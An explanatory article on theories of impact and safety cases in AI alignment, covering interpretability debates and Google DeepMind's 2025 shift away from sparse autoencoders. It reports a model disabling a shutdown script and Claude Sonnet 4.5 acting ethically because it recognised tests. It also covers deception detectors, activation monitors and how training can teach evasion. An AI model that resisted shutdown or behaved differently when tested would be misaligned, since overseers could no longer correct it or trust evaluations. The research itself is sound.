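# Theories of impact and explicit assumption lists in AI alignment research and safety cases

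## Theories of impact, assumption lists and safety cases explained

AI alignment is research on making AI systems do what their developers and users intend. Much of it is meant for systems more capable than any that exist, so researchers cannot yet test their methods on those systems. Whether a project will reduce risk therefore depends partly on assumptions that its own experiments cannot settle, such as what future systems will be like and what AI companies will do with the results, and some researchers write these assumptions down.

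A theory of impact, which many writers call a theory of change, is a stated chain of steps from a piece of research to a reduction in risk. An assumption list sets out the premises that a plan or argument relies on but does not establish. A condition of success is something that must turn out true, or that somebody must achieve, for a line of research to work. A safety case is an older and more formal document used in engineering. It presents a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given context, and it includes explicit assumptions within that argument.

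### One project, written up three ways

In an invented example, four researchers want to build a lie detector for language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT. The detector would read a model's activations, the numbers the model computes while producing an answer, and flag patterns that suggest deception.

The team's theory of impact begins with training a detector on a present-day model and showing that it separates deceptive answers from honest ones. AI companies then adopt the detector and run it on their new models. When a model deceives its overseers, the detector flags the deception, and the company withdraws or retrains the model before anyone is harmed.

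That story is easy to nod along to. The assumption list is less comfortable:

1. The team can collect examples that it can confidently label as deceptive or honest.
2. Deception leaves a trace in the activations that a detector can pick up.
3. A detector built on present models still works on more capable ones.
4. Companies run the detector on the models they deploy.
5. Companies act on an alarm, even when that delays a product.

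Premise 1 is already in doubt. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind argue that researchers lack the confidently labelled examples they would need to tell whether a deception detector works. They judge several proposed workarounds valuable but probably not enough on their own.

The team's condition of success might be that, within two years, the detector flags 95% of the lies in a test set built by an outside group, on a model that the team never trained on, with false alarms on fewer than one in a thousand honest answers. It will be clear whether the team has met that target, but the target covers only the first three premises. The team could meet it and still reduce no risk because no company used the detector.

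### Where theories of change and assumption lists come from

The theory of change comes from the evaluation of social programmes. Evaluators measured the outcomes of neighbourhood schemes that American foundations were funding to help poor families, but often could not explain why a scheme had worked or failed. In *Nothing as Practical as Good Theory* (1995), the sociologist Carol Weiss proposed that evaluators start from the theory behind a scheme, whether or not anyone had spelled it out, and lay out its assumptions in as much detail as possible.

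Weiss's worked example is a job-training course for disadvantaged young people. The theory is that if they are taught skills and work habits, they will find jobs. Weiss broke this into fifteen "micro-steps". Young people have to hear of the course, sign up and keep attending. The trainers have to be good. Jobs with adequate pay have to exist nearby, employers have to hire the trainees, and the trainees have to stay. Many of these links are weak, which Weiss thought explained why such programmes usually achieve so little. The best raise the employment rate by perhaps 5 to 10 percent. She also pointed out that the sponsors might never have considered a rival theory, for instance that the economy offers too few entry-level jobs, in which case training would do little.

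The method's early record was mixed. In *Theory-Based Evaluation in Practice*, Birckmayer and Weiss (2000) examined six published theory-based evaluations and found that the evaluators did not always connect their data to the programme's theory. In at least one case, though, the evaluation identified unnecessary parts of a programme.

Research is an awkward fit for a tool designed for programmes. In *Rethinking the Language of Research Impact*, Toomey, Marder and colleagues (2026) argue that a programme starts with a solution whereas research starts with a question, so nobody can reliably predict what the research will find or how others will use it. This is a good objection to a theory of impact presented as a forecast. It is weaker when researchers treat the theory as a set of guesses to check, and Toomey and colleagues accept that the exercise can prompt researchers to think about who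 might use their work and how.

Assumption lists also have a precursor in military planning. In *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993) described a method that RAND, an American research institute, had developed for the US Army. They observed that organisations rarely state the assumptions beneath their plans. Planners using the method identify the important assumptions, work out which could fail, choose warning signs to watch for, and then act both to keep the assumptions true and to prepare for their failure.

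### Safety cases: claim, argument and evidence

Accidents drove much of the spread of safety cases. *Regulatory reform*, an account by the consultancy Risktec, traces the concept to the British nuclear industry and the Nuclear Installations Act of 1965, with wider adoption after the industrial accidents at Flixborough in 1974 and Seveso in 1976. Kelly (2011) notes in *Introduction to Safety Cases* that earlier safety standards often rested on prescriptive codes, which told an operator what to do. Under a safety case regime, the operator has to argue that the system is safe. The practice also spread to defence, where the *Tornado Safety Case Report* (2004) applied it to a combat aircraft. Civil aviation has been slower to adopt it. Zotov (2021) reported in *Moving From SMS to Safety Case* that regulators did not yet widely require safety cases there, although some operators wrote them anyway.

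A claim in a safety case is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the operators will find out if this model deceives them". Evidence is material that bears on a claim, such as test results or incident logs. The argument connects the two by breaking the main claim into smaller claims that would together establish it, and breaking those down in turn until each one rests on evidence.

Industry used to write safety arguments almost entirely as prose, according to the University of York's *The Goal Structuring Notation (GSN)*. In the early 1990s, researchers at York devised Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which presents the argument as a diagram. In the Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021), a rectangle stands for a claim, a parallelogram for the reasoning that links a claim to the claims below it, and a circle for an item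 of evidence. An oval marked with the letter A stands for an assumption, "an intentionally unsubstantiated statement".

One example in the standard is an argument that a system is safe because its designers have eliminated all the hazards. An oval beside it contains the assumption that they have identified every credible hazard. An assumption applies to all of the argument below the point where the author attaches it, so a large part of a diagram can depend on a single oval. In a safety case for the lie detector, the oval might contain "the labels in the test set are correct". If the labels are wrong, every test result below that point loses its value as evidence.

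GSN also has a hollow diamond for claims deliberately left undeveloped, so readers can distinguish assumptions from claims that still need an argument. This matters for safety case sketches, which researchers write before all the evidence exists. In 2024, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) set out plans for sketches covering models more advanced than those of the time, and acknowledged that these would rely on assumptions about the results of future experiments.

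The Safety-Critical Systems Club itself stresses that using the notation does not guarantee that an argument is sound. Some safety cases have failed badly, including the one for Britain's Nimrod aircraft.

### The arithmetic of a chain

Suppose the lie-detector team is fairly confident of everything on its list and gives each premise a probability of 80%. Suppose also that the premises are independent, meaning that learning that one is true would not change the odds on the others. The chance that all five hold is then the product:

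0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33

So a team that is 80% sure of each step should still bet two to one against the plan as a whole.

Safety cases need much higher confidence than that. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) worked through a small fragment of a safety case about AI and cyberattacks that required seven probabilities. For 95% confidence in the fragment's main claim, each probability had to be about 99.3%. They doubted that anyone could reach such figures, especially for judgements about the future.

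Real premises are rarely independent. A company that runs the detector is probably also more likely to heed it, so premise 5 is more probable if premise 4 holds. If the probability of premise 5 rises from 80% to 95%, the chance for the whole chain goes from 33% to about 39%. In general, the chance for the whole chain is the probability of the first premise, times the probability of the second given the first, times the probability of the third given the first two, and so on, whether or not the premises are independent.

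Correlation can also lower the chance that all the premises hold. For example, a detector sensitive enough to pick up faint traces of deception may raise so many false alarms that companies stop acting on them. For five premises at 80% each, the chance that all hold can be anywhere from zero to 80%. It is 80% if they all hold or fail together, and zero if no two can fail together, because the five 20% chances of failure then add up to 100%. Barrett and colleagues use this pessimistic calculation, the "sum of doubts", as a lower bound. They describe the sum as exact when the doubts are independent, but it is exact only when no two doubts can be realised together. In their example, the claims share a budget, a team and research insights, any of which could make several claims fail at once.

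The multiplication has the side effect of penalizing thoroughness. When an author adds an overlooked premise to the list, the score falls, although the project is no riskier than before. A short list may therefore score highly only because its author overlooked some premises.

A single chain can also understate a project's chances, because the project may work by more than one route. Weiss gives the example of counselling, which might help a young person through emotional support or through practical information about jobs. The lie detector might also help researchers discover which training methods produce deception, even if no company deployed it. If this second route also has five premises at 80%, and the two routes are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.67², or about 55%. If both routes depend on the same labelled examples, the chance is about 52%.

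None of these figures is more reliable than the 80% used to calculate it. Barrett and colleagues found it hard to put credible numbers on confidence, but thought that trying could still improve a safety case.

### Four tests of a stated premise

Readers can largely judge how useful a written premise is by asking whether it is specific, whether anyone can check it, whether the argument depends on it, and whether the author states what follows if it is false.

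"Our work will contribute to safer AI" does not work as a premise, because it is hard to imagine a finding that would contradict it. Weiss had this worry about theories of change. Unless the authors state both what they assume and what they do not, it may be hard to decide when the evidence counts against the theory. Premise 3 on the team's list is better but still vague. A specific version would be that a detector trained on one model loses at most five percentage points of accuracy on that model's successor.

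A premise can be specific and still be impossible to check in time. The team cannot observe whether a much more capable model would learn to hide from the detector, since no such model exists. But it could train a present-day model to evade the detector and measure how quickly the model succeeds, which is only a partial check but could reveal a problem early.

The third question comes from the RAND method. Dewar and colleagues counted an assumption as important if its negation would significantly change the plan, and Dewar's later book, *Assumption-Based Planning*, switched to the term "load-bearing". The lie-detector project would become more expensive if computing costs stopped falling, but it could not go ahead without reliable labels. Even a list of twenty assumptions can omit the most important one.

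The last question is the easiest for authors to skip. RAND's planners attach "signposts" to their assumptions, meaning events or thresholds that show an assumption is failing, and prepare "hedging actions" in case it does. For the lie-detector team, a signpost could be that two outside labellers disagree on more than a tenth of the examples by June. The team could commit to stopping work on the detector at that point and working on the labelling problem instead. Without such a commitment, the team can see an assumption fail and still carry on as before.

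### Before or after the choice

A document can pass all four tests and still have no effect on what anyone does, because its authors wrote it too late. Ex ante writing comes before a choice of research and could alter it, while post hoc writing explains or defends a choice already made.

If the team draws up its list in January, before it has settled on a project, it may well see that premise 1 looks shaky and switch to a rival project that needs no labelled examples. By December, when the detector is finished and the paper needs an introduction, the same list can no longer affect which project the team chooses. The team also faces different temptations then. Toomey and colleagues warn that theories of change meant to offer certainty can lead teams to over-claim or to reverse-engineer their results to fit the model. They add that teams rarely revise these documents.

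Assumption lists written after the fact can still help critics find the weak premise and inform the next choice, including whether to continue. Dewar describes assumption-based planning as primarily a "post-planning" tool, one that planners apply to a plan they already have. In 1987 its developers examined a military doctrine that had been drafted but was still only a proposal. They found an unstated assumption that the United States would keep its lead in sophisticated long-range weapons, and the finding led to changes in the text.

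Even an assumption list written in advance shows only that its authors could have chosen differently. To show that they did, one would need to know what they would have chosen without the list. Dewar and colleagues likewise acknowledged that following a single plan over time could not prove that their own method worked unless a competing plan ran in parallel, so they instead asked whether planners found it useful.

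## Nineteen reasons for interpretability, written after the research had begun

Interpretability is the study of what a neural network computes internally. Developers can inspect every number inside a network and still not know how it arrives at an answer, so researchers look for structure in those numbers. The lie detector in the earlier example would be an interpretability tool. In mechanistic interpretability, a more ambitious branch, researchers try to work out a network's algorithm piece by piece, starting from its smallest components.

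Interpretability was already an active field in March 2022, when Neel Nanda's *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* (2022) collected 19 arguments he had heard for how the research might reduce existential risk from AI. Nanda, then an interpretability researcher at the AI company Anthropic, wanted to think more clearly about why his work mattered. He wrote the post in one to three hours and called its contents "pretty scattered and early stage thoughts". The list now has a twentieth entry, which he credits to Tao Lin.

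### What the list contains

Nanda warned that he had not thought hard about his categories and that some entries overlapped. The table groups the original 19 reasons by who would have to act on the research.

| Who acts | Theories of impact |
|---|---|
| Researchers learn more about AI | Speeding up other alignment research; predicting future systems; testing threat models against real examples; forecasting sudden jumps in capability or alignment |
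| Developers check their models | Auditing a finished model; auditing it for deception only; catching misalignment during training, before a model can hide it; stopping bad training runs early |
| Developers train models differently | Improving human feedback; checking each step of recursive training schemes; putting an interpretability tool into the training objective |
| Companies, regulators and the research community change their behaviour | Trust between developers; a norm of inspecting models before release; better regulation; two shifts in the culture of machine learning |
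| People or other AI systems use what a model knows | Learning from a model instead of deploying it; training AI systems to interpret stronger ones |
| Nobody in particular | Understanding a black box must surely help somehow |

Most entries are a sentence or two long and leave their premises unstated. Spelling out three of them shows how much they assume.

The first reason is to audit a finished model. Before release, researchers examine the model's internals for signs of misalignment. If they find any, the developer holds the model back and tries again. This reduces risk only if the tools find problems that ordinary testing misses and the model does no serious harm before the audit. The developer also has to act on a bad result and know how to build a better model, and competitors must not release an equally dangerous model in the meantime.

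A developer could also use the tools during training, by adding a penalty to the loss (the score that training adjusts the network to lower) whenever a tool detects deception. For this to work, the tool must recognise deception and the penalty must not make the model useless. The hardest condition to meet is that training removes the deception rather than pushing it into a form the tool cannot detect. Nanda offered an ambitious version, in which nothing can evade the tool, and a modest one, in which evading it is difficult enough that training tends to favour honest models.

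In "microscope AI", developers train a model on a difficult subject but never let it act in the world. Researchers study its internals to learn what it has learned, then use that knowledge to do tasks themselves. This works only if the model contains knowledge that humans lack, people can extract and understand it, and it is enough for the tasks they wanted AI to do. Companies also have to forgo an AI agent that would probably earn them more money.

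### Counting the conditions

Nanda ran a small discussion group that rated the 19 theories out of ten, though he told readers not to take the scores seriously. Speeding up other alignment research came first and trust between developers came last. Auditing a finished model came third but was the most controversial of the highly rated theories.

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, explained his doubts about auditing in a comment under the post. He argued that if an audit finds the model safe, the developer would have been fine without it, and if it finds the model lethal, the developer holds it back and somebody else destroys the world. The developer could use the evidence to convince everyone else and so gain time, but this helps only if the model would otherwise have been deceptive, people were still uncertain about the risk, the evidence convinced most of them, and the extra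 time changed the outcome. Using interpretability tools in training requires only that the model would otherwise have been deceptive and that the tools remove the deception.

Shah acknowledged that the probability of each condition matters as well as the number of conditions. Both routes require that the model would otherwise have been deceptive, so that condition doesn't affect the comparison. If each of the other three conditions for auditing has an 80% chance of holding, given the ones before it, the chance that all three hold is 0.8³, or about 51%. Training with the tools is then the better choice only if it has more than a 51% chance of removing the deception. Nanda doubted that it would remove the deception, because he expected the pressure of training to break the tool.

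In March 2023 Shah added that his comment had understated the value of auditing, because competitors who know that a developer audits its models deeply worry less that it will release something risky, and so have less reason to race it. He had no strong opinion on how such effects would play out. His original argument had considered only what a developer does with an audit's results, but this benefit could exist even if no audit ever found a problem.

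### Nineteen weak reasons and one shared premise

A long list can look reassuring even when every entry is doubtful. If the 19 theories are independent and each has only a 5% chance of holding, the chance that all of them fail is 0.95¹⁹, or about 38%. The chance that at least one holds is therefore about 62%.

Now suppose that all 19 depend on one premise, for instance that researchers can learn to read the internals of advanced models reliably, and that this premise has a 30% chance of being true. If each theory still has a 5% chance overall, it must have a one-in-six chance when the premise is true, since 0.30 × 1/6 = 0.05. The chance that at least one theory holds is then:

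0.30 × (1 − (5/6)¹⁹) ≈ 0.30 × 0.97 ≈ 0.29

So the chance falls from 62% to 29%, although no single theory has become less likely. Doubling the list to 38 theories would raise the chance to 86% if they were independent, but only to just under 30% if they share the premise, because the chance can't exceed the probability of the premise itself. A researcher in that position should test the premise rather than look for a twentieth theory.

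Nanda's list falls somewhere between the two cases. The audits, the training tools and microscope AI all require methods that work on advanced models. One of the cultural theories requires much less. It says that as researchers come to expect a better understanding of models, they may notice how little they understand now. Nanda also described auditing for deception as a theory that could apply if interpretability is harder than he hoped, since it might require only partial success. A theory that could still hold if the common premise is false adds more to the list than another theory that depends on that premise.

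### Segerie's case against the list

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie's *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (August 2023) criticised nearly every entry. Segerie taught AI safety courses and had steered students towards interpretability. He said he had erred on the side of making his claims too strong, to start a discussion.

Much of Segerie's case was that whatever people want to do with interpretability, they can probably do it better without it. Auditors were finding misbehaviour by talking to models, and interpretability had not helped anyone find jailbreaks, the prompts that get a chatbot to break its rules. Developers who want more trust between companies could work on governance directly. Nanda had suggested that understanding a model is bound to help, and Segerie replied that money and researchers are limited.

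Segerie also doubted that interpretability could predict future systems. Nanda had cited induction heads, components that help a language model continue a pattern from earlier in the text, as evidence that models may gain abilities suddenly during training. Segerie replied that researchers had seen the jump by measuring the model's performance, and that interpretability only showed that the jump coincided with the appearance of the heads.

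Segerie was blunter about deception, and called auditing for it "out of reach". He cited a scale by Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, with eight levels of interpretability technology. Only the top two levels offered some means of combating deception, and Segerie judged that the field had reached level two. An audit may also have nothing to find, because, as Hubinger had pointed out, a model that has never had a chance to seize power need not be planning to, just as a factory cleaning robot need not be planning for life in a jungle.

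Segerie argued that listing every feature inside a model and looking for dangerous ones would not solve this. A feature that responds to pictures of guns might belong to a dangerous system or to one that recognises dangerous objects. He thought the danger lay in high-level abilities such as hacking, which no single feature reveals.

Finally, he argued that the research could do harm by helping developers build more capable systems or by giving them a false sense of control. Anyone listing its benefits should therefore, in his view, also explain why they outweigh the harms. He also worried about how many beginners were going into interpretability. At the end of one training programme in June 2023, 14 of the 16 research projects were on the subject. The programme's organiser replied that the projects were meant to teach engineering skills, so the count may overstate how many participants had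 chosen interpretability as a career.

### The replies

Richard Ngo rejected the whole approach in a comment. He argued that major breakthroughs open up possibilities people could not have imagined, and that nobody could have described the uses of electricity before knowing what it was. He thought alignment researchers reasoned backwards from desired outcomes too much and did too little research that gives them useful feedback. But he agreed that junior researchers were probably overweighting interpretability.

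Segerie objected that this "proves too much", since it would excuse any research from scrutiny. Ngo answered that researchers should look for deep problems with fascinating phenomena and rapid feedback from reality. These criteria do exclude some research, but they are criteria for good science in general. Plenty of research could meet them without making AI any safer, so they cannot replace a theory of impact for someone whose goal is to reduce risk.

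Shah gave a more specific defence in reply to Segerie's request for a written plan from DeepMind and OpenAI. He saw interpretability as a bet on creating new capabilities for alignment researchers to use. In a debate between two AI systems, for example, one debater might be able to criticise the other's internal reasoning as well as its stated arguments. He did not try too hard to derive current projects from such scenarios, because he thought it very difficult to predict which capabilities would emerge. He also pointed out that two of Segerie's objections, that developers can misuse the technique and that a model trained against a check may learn to fool it, apply to any technique for building aligned models.

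Ryan Greenblatt thought mechanistic interpretability probably had to succeed "very ambitiously" to be useful. He thought researchers would have to account for 90% of the optimisation that had gone into almost any randomly selected part of a model. His 90% requirement is closer to a usable condition of success than anything on Nanda's list, because it includes a quantity and a threshold. By his estimate, a well-known study of curve detectors in an image network had probably managed well under 10%. Hubinger, whose doubts about detecting deception Segerie had quoted, replied that he thought the methods without interpretability were even harder.

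In a later review of his post, Nanda largely agreed with Ngo and Shah. He went back and forth on whether to think about theories of impact day to day or simply do good science. Either way, he preferred having several theories in mind to working backwards from a single fragile one. His team changed direction in 2025, as he explains in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

### Which objections survived

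More than a year after his post, Segerie reviewed its claims and gave each a rough probability of having been right. He was over 90% confident that interpretability had still not reliably predicted future systems, and he was still confident that too many junior researchers had been working on it.

He retreated on several other points. He now thought "out of reach" was a little too strong for auditing deception, though he still thought auditing without interpretability was much simpler. Sparse autoencoders, a technique for splitting a network's activity into many separate features, had worked better than he expected. He now gave less than a 10% chance that useful interpretability results would be too dangerous to publish, as he had claimed. On microscope AI, he credited a 2023 study that extracted new concepts from the chess program AlphaZero and used them to help skilled players. At least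 for chess, the study supports two premises of the theory, that the model contained knowledge people lacked and that people could learn it.

Segerie marked his central claim, that other methods do the job better, as unsure. He wrote that he could not name a mechanistic technique that beat older methods at a practical goal on a realistic task, but the same review mentions a group that claimed to have done this when controlling a model's output. Because he was grading his own work, his retractions are more credible than the points he upheld.

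Later defenders of interpretability mostly did not dispute the comparison with other methods. In *Against blanket arguments against interpretability*, Dmitry Vaintrob argued only that interpretability could plausibly work. He conceded that a network could in principle hide deception undetectably, but argued that the networks produced by training are not arbitrary programs. Engineers can formally verify many important programs, even though no method works for all possible programs. He was most sympathetic to the worry that dangerous AI will arrive before interpretability tools are ready. He gave none of his optimistic scenarios more than a 50% chance, and did not claim that they made interpretability more important than coordination or testing. His argument supports doing some interpretability research but does not establish how much.

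Christopher Potts of Stanford University made a broader defence of interpretability in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), listing technical improvements that came out of the field, including an image classifier from 2013 and newer model designs inspired by induction heads. On safety, however, he shared much of Segerie's view of the field's record, writing that interpretability had "not really come close" to its goal. When OpenAI's GPT-4o began flattering its users excessively, people noticed from its behaviour, and as far as the public knew, developers fixed it without any mechanistic analysis. If his own livelihood depended on assessing a model's risks, Potts would rely on adversarial testing in the near term and invest in interpretability for the long term.

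There is little evidence that either document changed what people worked on. Several people told Nanda that they appreciated his list. Abram Demski, who was considering more interpretability work, read Segerie's post to see whether it would dissuade him, and reported that it "mostly didn't". Segerie moved away from interpretability and co-founded the French Center for AI Safety. His is the clearest case of work matching a written argument, but it is unclear from his post whether the argument came before or after his change of mind. He was pleased that training programmes had diversified their curricula, but did not claim that his post was the cause.

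### How reasons come to follow choices

People often choose a research field because it suits their skills, a good mentor works in it, or the problems are interesting. When a funder or student later asks how the work reduces risk, these researchers look for an answer that supports what they are already doing. They may stop at the first good answer and never search as hard for reasons to leave the field. This is post hoc rationalisation, and people can do it without being dishonest. Segerie said that he had a background in mathematics and machine learning, wondered how to reuse it, and went into interpretability "without asking too many questions".

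People can also be wrong about why they chose something. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) tested this with photographs of faces in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*. Scientific American's *When Free Choice Is an Illusion* describes the set-up. A researcher held up two photographs of women, and the participant picked the one they found more attractive. In some trials the researchers secretly swapped the photographs, handed the participant the one they had rejected, and asked them to explain why they had chosen it.

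Participants failed to notice conspicuous mismatches and gave reasons for choices they had never made, an effect Johansson and colleagues named "choice blindness". According to the British Psychological Society, the explanations given after a switch did not differ from genuine ones in emotional engagement, detail or confidence. Johansson told the society that later interviews had ruled out that participants noticed the switch but were afraid to mention it.

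The same group later repeated the experiment with jam and tea, secretly swapping the contents of the sample containers. Participants detected no more than a third of the swaps overall. Even when the flavours were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, they detected no more than half.

*How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2006) presented choice blindness as a way to continue the work of the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. Nisbett and Wilson had argued in 1977 that people often explain their behaviour with a plausible theory about its causes, because they have no direct access to the real ones.

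These experiments involve quick, low-stakes choices, whereas researchers may spend months choosing a field and years working in it. We therefore cannot infer from the experiments how often theories of impact are rationalisations. But they do show that a detailed, confident explanation is weak evidence that the stated reason caused the choice.

Readers can look for other signs that a theory of impact is post hoc:

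- The author wrote it after committing to the work, with no decision pending.
- Every reason favours the work, and the author mentions no harms or costs.
- The author never compares the work with other ways of reaching the same goal.
- When one reason fails, the author replaces it and carries on with the same projects.
- The author would work on the same things if a different theory on the list were the true one.
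- No stated finding would lead the author to stop.

Nanda's list clearly shows the first of these, and it neither compares interpretability systematically with other research nor names a finding that would count against the field. But he also published the group's ratings, explained where he disagreed with them and asked for arguments he had missed. He presented the list as arguments he had heard, a more modest claim than saying they had guided his career. None of the signs proves rationalisation, since an author may leave out comparisons simply because the post took two hours to write.

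### When a late reason is still a good one

Whether an argument is true doesn't depend on when someone thought of it. If audits of a model's internals would prevent a disaster, they would do so even if Nanda thought of them after joining the field. Potts notes that people considered number theory irrelevant until it became useful for modern encryption. Neural networks had a similar history. If mathematicians had demanded a theory of impact from number theorists, they would have missed the use in encryption, because nobody could yet describe it.

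Such examples leave out the fields that looked irrelevant and stayed that way, so a funder cannot use them to estimate how likely an obscure field is to prove useful. Long lists of reasons have a similar problem. Once many clever people work in a field and want it to matter, somebody will probably produce 19 plausible arguments for it, whether or not it is useful. The list's existence is therefore weak evidence of the field's usefulness, and readers have to judge each argument separately.

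*Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, by Orgad, Barez and colleagues, suggests one way to do that. It reports growing concern that much interpretability work has had no practical impact, and proposes evaluating the work by whether its insights enable concrete decisions and interventions outside interpretability research. For the auditing theory, that would mean looking for a model that a developer held back or retrained because of something researchers found inside it.

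## Google DeepMind's interpretability team changes direction in 2025

By 2025 Neel Nanda, who had compiled the 2022 longlist, was leading Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team. In March the team reported disappointing experiments and cut back work on the technique it had focused on for much of 2024. In December it published a new way of choosing projects that puts a theory of impact near the start. Because the team published its failed results and its reasons for the change, outsiders can ask how much the theory of impact influenced it.

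### The bet on sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that learns to express a model's activations as a combination of a few entries, called latents, from a large dictionary. Researchers hoped each latent would match a concept people recognise, so they could read off which concepts a model was using.

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) explains why the team had worked on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). It hoped SAEs would make any activation interpretable, which would have made much other interpretability work easier. In the meantime, it measured progress by how accurately an SAE could reconstruct activations from a small number of latents. But nobody knew how accurate the reconstruction needed to be, or what a better score would make possible.

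Later evidence suggests that this score was a poor guide. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four leading SAE designs on artificial data whose true features were known. Three of them captured about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7–9% of the features.

The team eventually tested SAEs in a different way, reasoning that if SAEs were ever going to help with ambitious goals, they should already make something possible that was not possible before. Experiments could provide evidence against this premise, which was not true of most entries on the longlist.

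### Detecting harmful prompts

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, all members of the team, reported the results in March 2025. They trained classifiers on the activations of Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's open models, to detect whether a user was asking for something harmful. They used 4,046 prompts for training and 3,850 prompts from different datasets for testing. Some of the harmful prompts contained jailbreaks, and some of the harmless ones contained alarming text with an innocent instruction, such as to repeat it in capital letters. The jailbreaks and instructions in the test set did not appear in the training data, because a detector that fails on new ones is of little use.

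The baseline was a linear probe, a simple classifier that multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. The team compared it with a classifier that could use only a few SAE latents. They expected the SAE classifier to do better on unfamiliar prompts, because a classifier built from a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in the training data.

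The linear probe instead generalized better than the SAE-based classifiers. The team scored each classifier by the chance that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1. The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and about 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. A classifier using a single SAE latent could not fit the training data. One using about 20 latents did well on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

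Part of the reason was that SAEs lose information. When the team trained a linear probe on an SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations, performance fell by 0.002 on familiar prompts but 0.048 on unfamiliar ones.

SAEs did help the team check its data. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, because only the harmless dataset contained questions. The team removed this and similar flaws before running the comparison. Removing them also helped the linear probe, so the comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs.

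### What the team cut, and whether the test was fair

Smith and colleagues called the results "disheartening but not enough to pivot on their own". They also cited other groups' negative findings, though these were not all independent, because Nanda and Rajamanoharan had co-written one of the studies. That study, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), found that simple baselines could match SAEs on several tasks where SAEs had looked promising. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers admit that they "really wanted SAEs to win". Promising early results had misled them, and the advantage disappeared each time they tried hard to find a strong baseline.

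The team stopped prioritising fundamental research on SAEs and turned to other projects, including work on models that write out a chain of thought before they answer. It kept using SAEs as a tool for exploration, and said it might return to the research if it saw a particularly important and tractable direction or significant progress on the technique's main flaws. In December 2025 it still released a second version of Gemma Scope, its public collection of SAEs.

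Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, doubted that the experiment tested what the team thought it did. He argued that even an SAE that split a model's activations perfectly into human concepts might not produce a classifier that works better on new prompts. He thought the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they rely on a few sensible concepts, and that a negative answer counts against interpretability in general rather than SAEs in particular. Nanda replied that detecting harmful intent matters in practice, so if linear probes can do it and SAEs cannot, that still counts against SAEs.

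Both points can be right. The result is good evidence that SAEs were the wrong tool for this task, but weaker evidence about other uses. Smith and colleagues said they had become much less sure that even an ideal SAE should have performed best. A proxy task can settle a premise only if success or failure on the task would follow from the premise, and the team had relied on intuition for that link.

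### From a theory of impact to a task for today

The December post describes two kinds of project. A focused project goes through four steps, which the team illustrates with the problem of models that can tell when researchers are testing them:

1. Start with a theory of impact. Developers need to evaluate how well aligned future models are, so that they can act on the answer.
2. Choose a "North Star", a nearer goal on the way there. In this case the goal is to stop models from acting differently when someone tests them.
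3. Find a proxy task that researchers can attempt now. They take a present-day model that behaves differently in tests and try to suppress that behaviour.
4. Try the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning, and develop new ones only if those fail.

The team checks a proxy task by asking whether success on it would make researchers believe they had moved closer to the North Star. If not, they need another task. They also have to keep looking for ways that success on the task could fail to bring them closer to the North Star. For example, a lie detector that catches only open admissions such as "I should lie now" could do very well on a test set and still miss strategic deception.

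Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 illustrates this. Before releasing the model, the company ran its usual alignment tests and found that the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%. But the model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. A team led by Jack Lindsey computed the difference between the model's activations on two prompts, one suggesting a test and the other a real user. They then subtracted that difference from its activations while it ran, a technique called steering. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to roughly 8%.

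Steering itself might have caused the 8% rather than uncovered it, if the subtracted pattern contained something related to misbehaviour. Google DeepMind doubts that this happened but says researchers must check for it.

Sometimes the simplest method, reading a model's reasoning, is enough to explain its behaviour. In another experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems. The team read its reasoning and concluded, without needing to examine the model's internals, that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When the prompt made clear that the shutdown came first, the model always complied. The team says it no longer believes that methods using a model's internals are inherently more rigorous, which concedes much of Segerie's 2023 case against interpretability.

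Exploratory projects begin with curiosity. Researchers choose a setting that resembles future systems in some important way, explore it for a fixed period (the team aims for two weeks), and then look for a proxy task that confirms what they think they have found. If they can't find one, they should normally move on, though they may extend the deadline once.

The post's section "Which Beliefs Are Load-Bearing?" names two premises, that the main aim is for artificial general intelligence (AGI) to go well and that the work should produce benefits within about ten years. It then explains what changes for readers who reject them. The post says that someone who simply wants to understand neural networks has less need of a North Star but should still test their insights on objective tasks, and that someone confident that AGI is very far off will share less of the team's urgency. Few theories of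 impact are this explicit about which conclusions depend on which premises. The post sets no date or result for reviewing the new approach, so it is less clear what would make the team abandon it.

### Theories that fit the tools

The team put its theories of impact in a companion post, *How Can Interpretability Researchers Help AGI Go Well?*, because it thought readers might accept its method but reject its priorities. The post describes several ways interpretability could help. Researchers could investigate a model that has done something harmful to find out whether it was scheming or confused. They could help other safety researchers, for instance by suppressing a model's awareness that it is being tested. They could build monitors that need little compute and watch a model's activations for signs of sabotage. They could also use a model's internals to influence what it learns in training.

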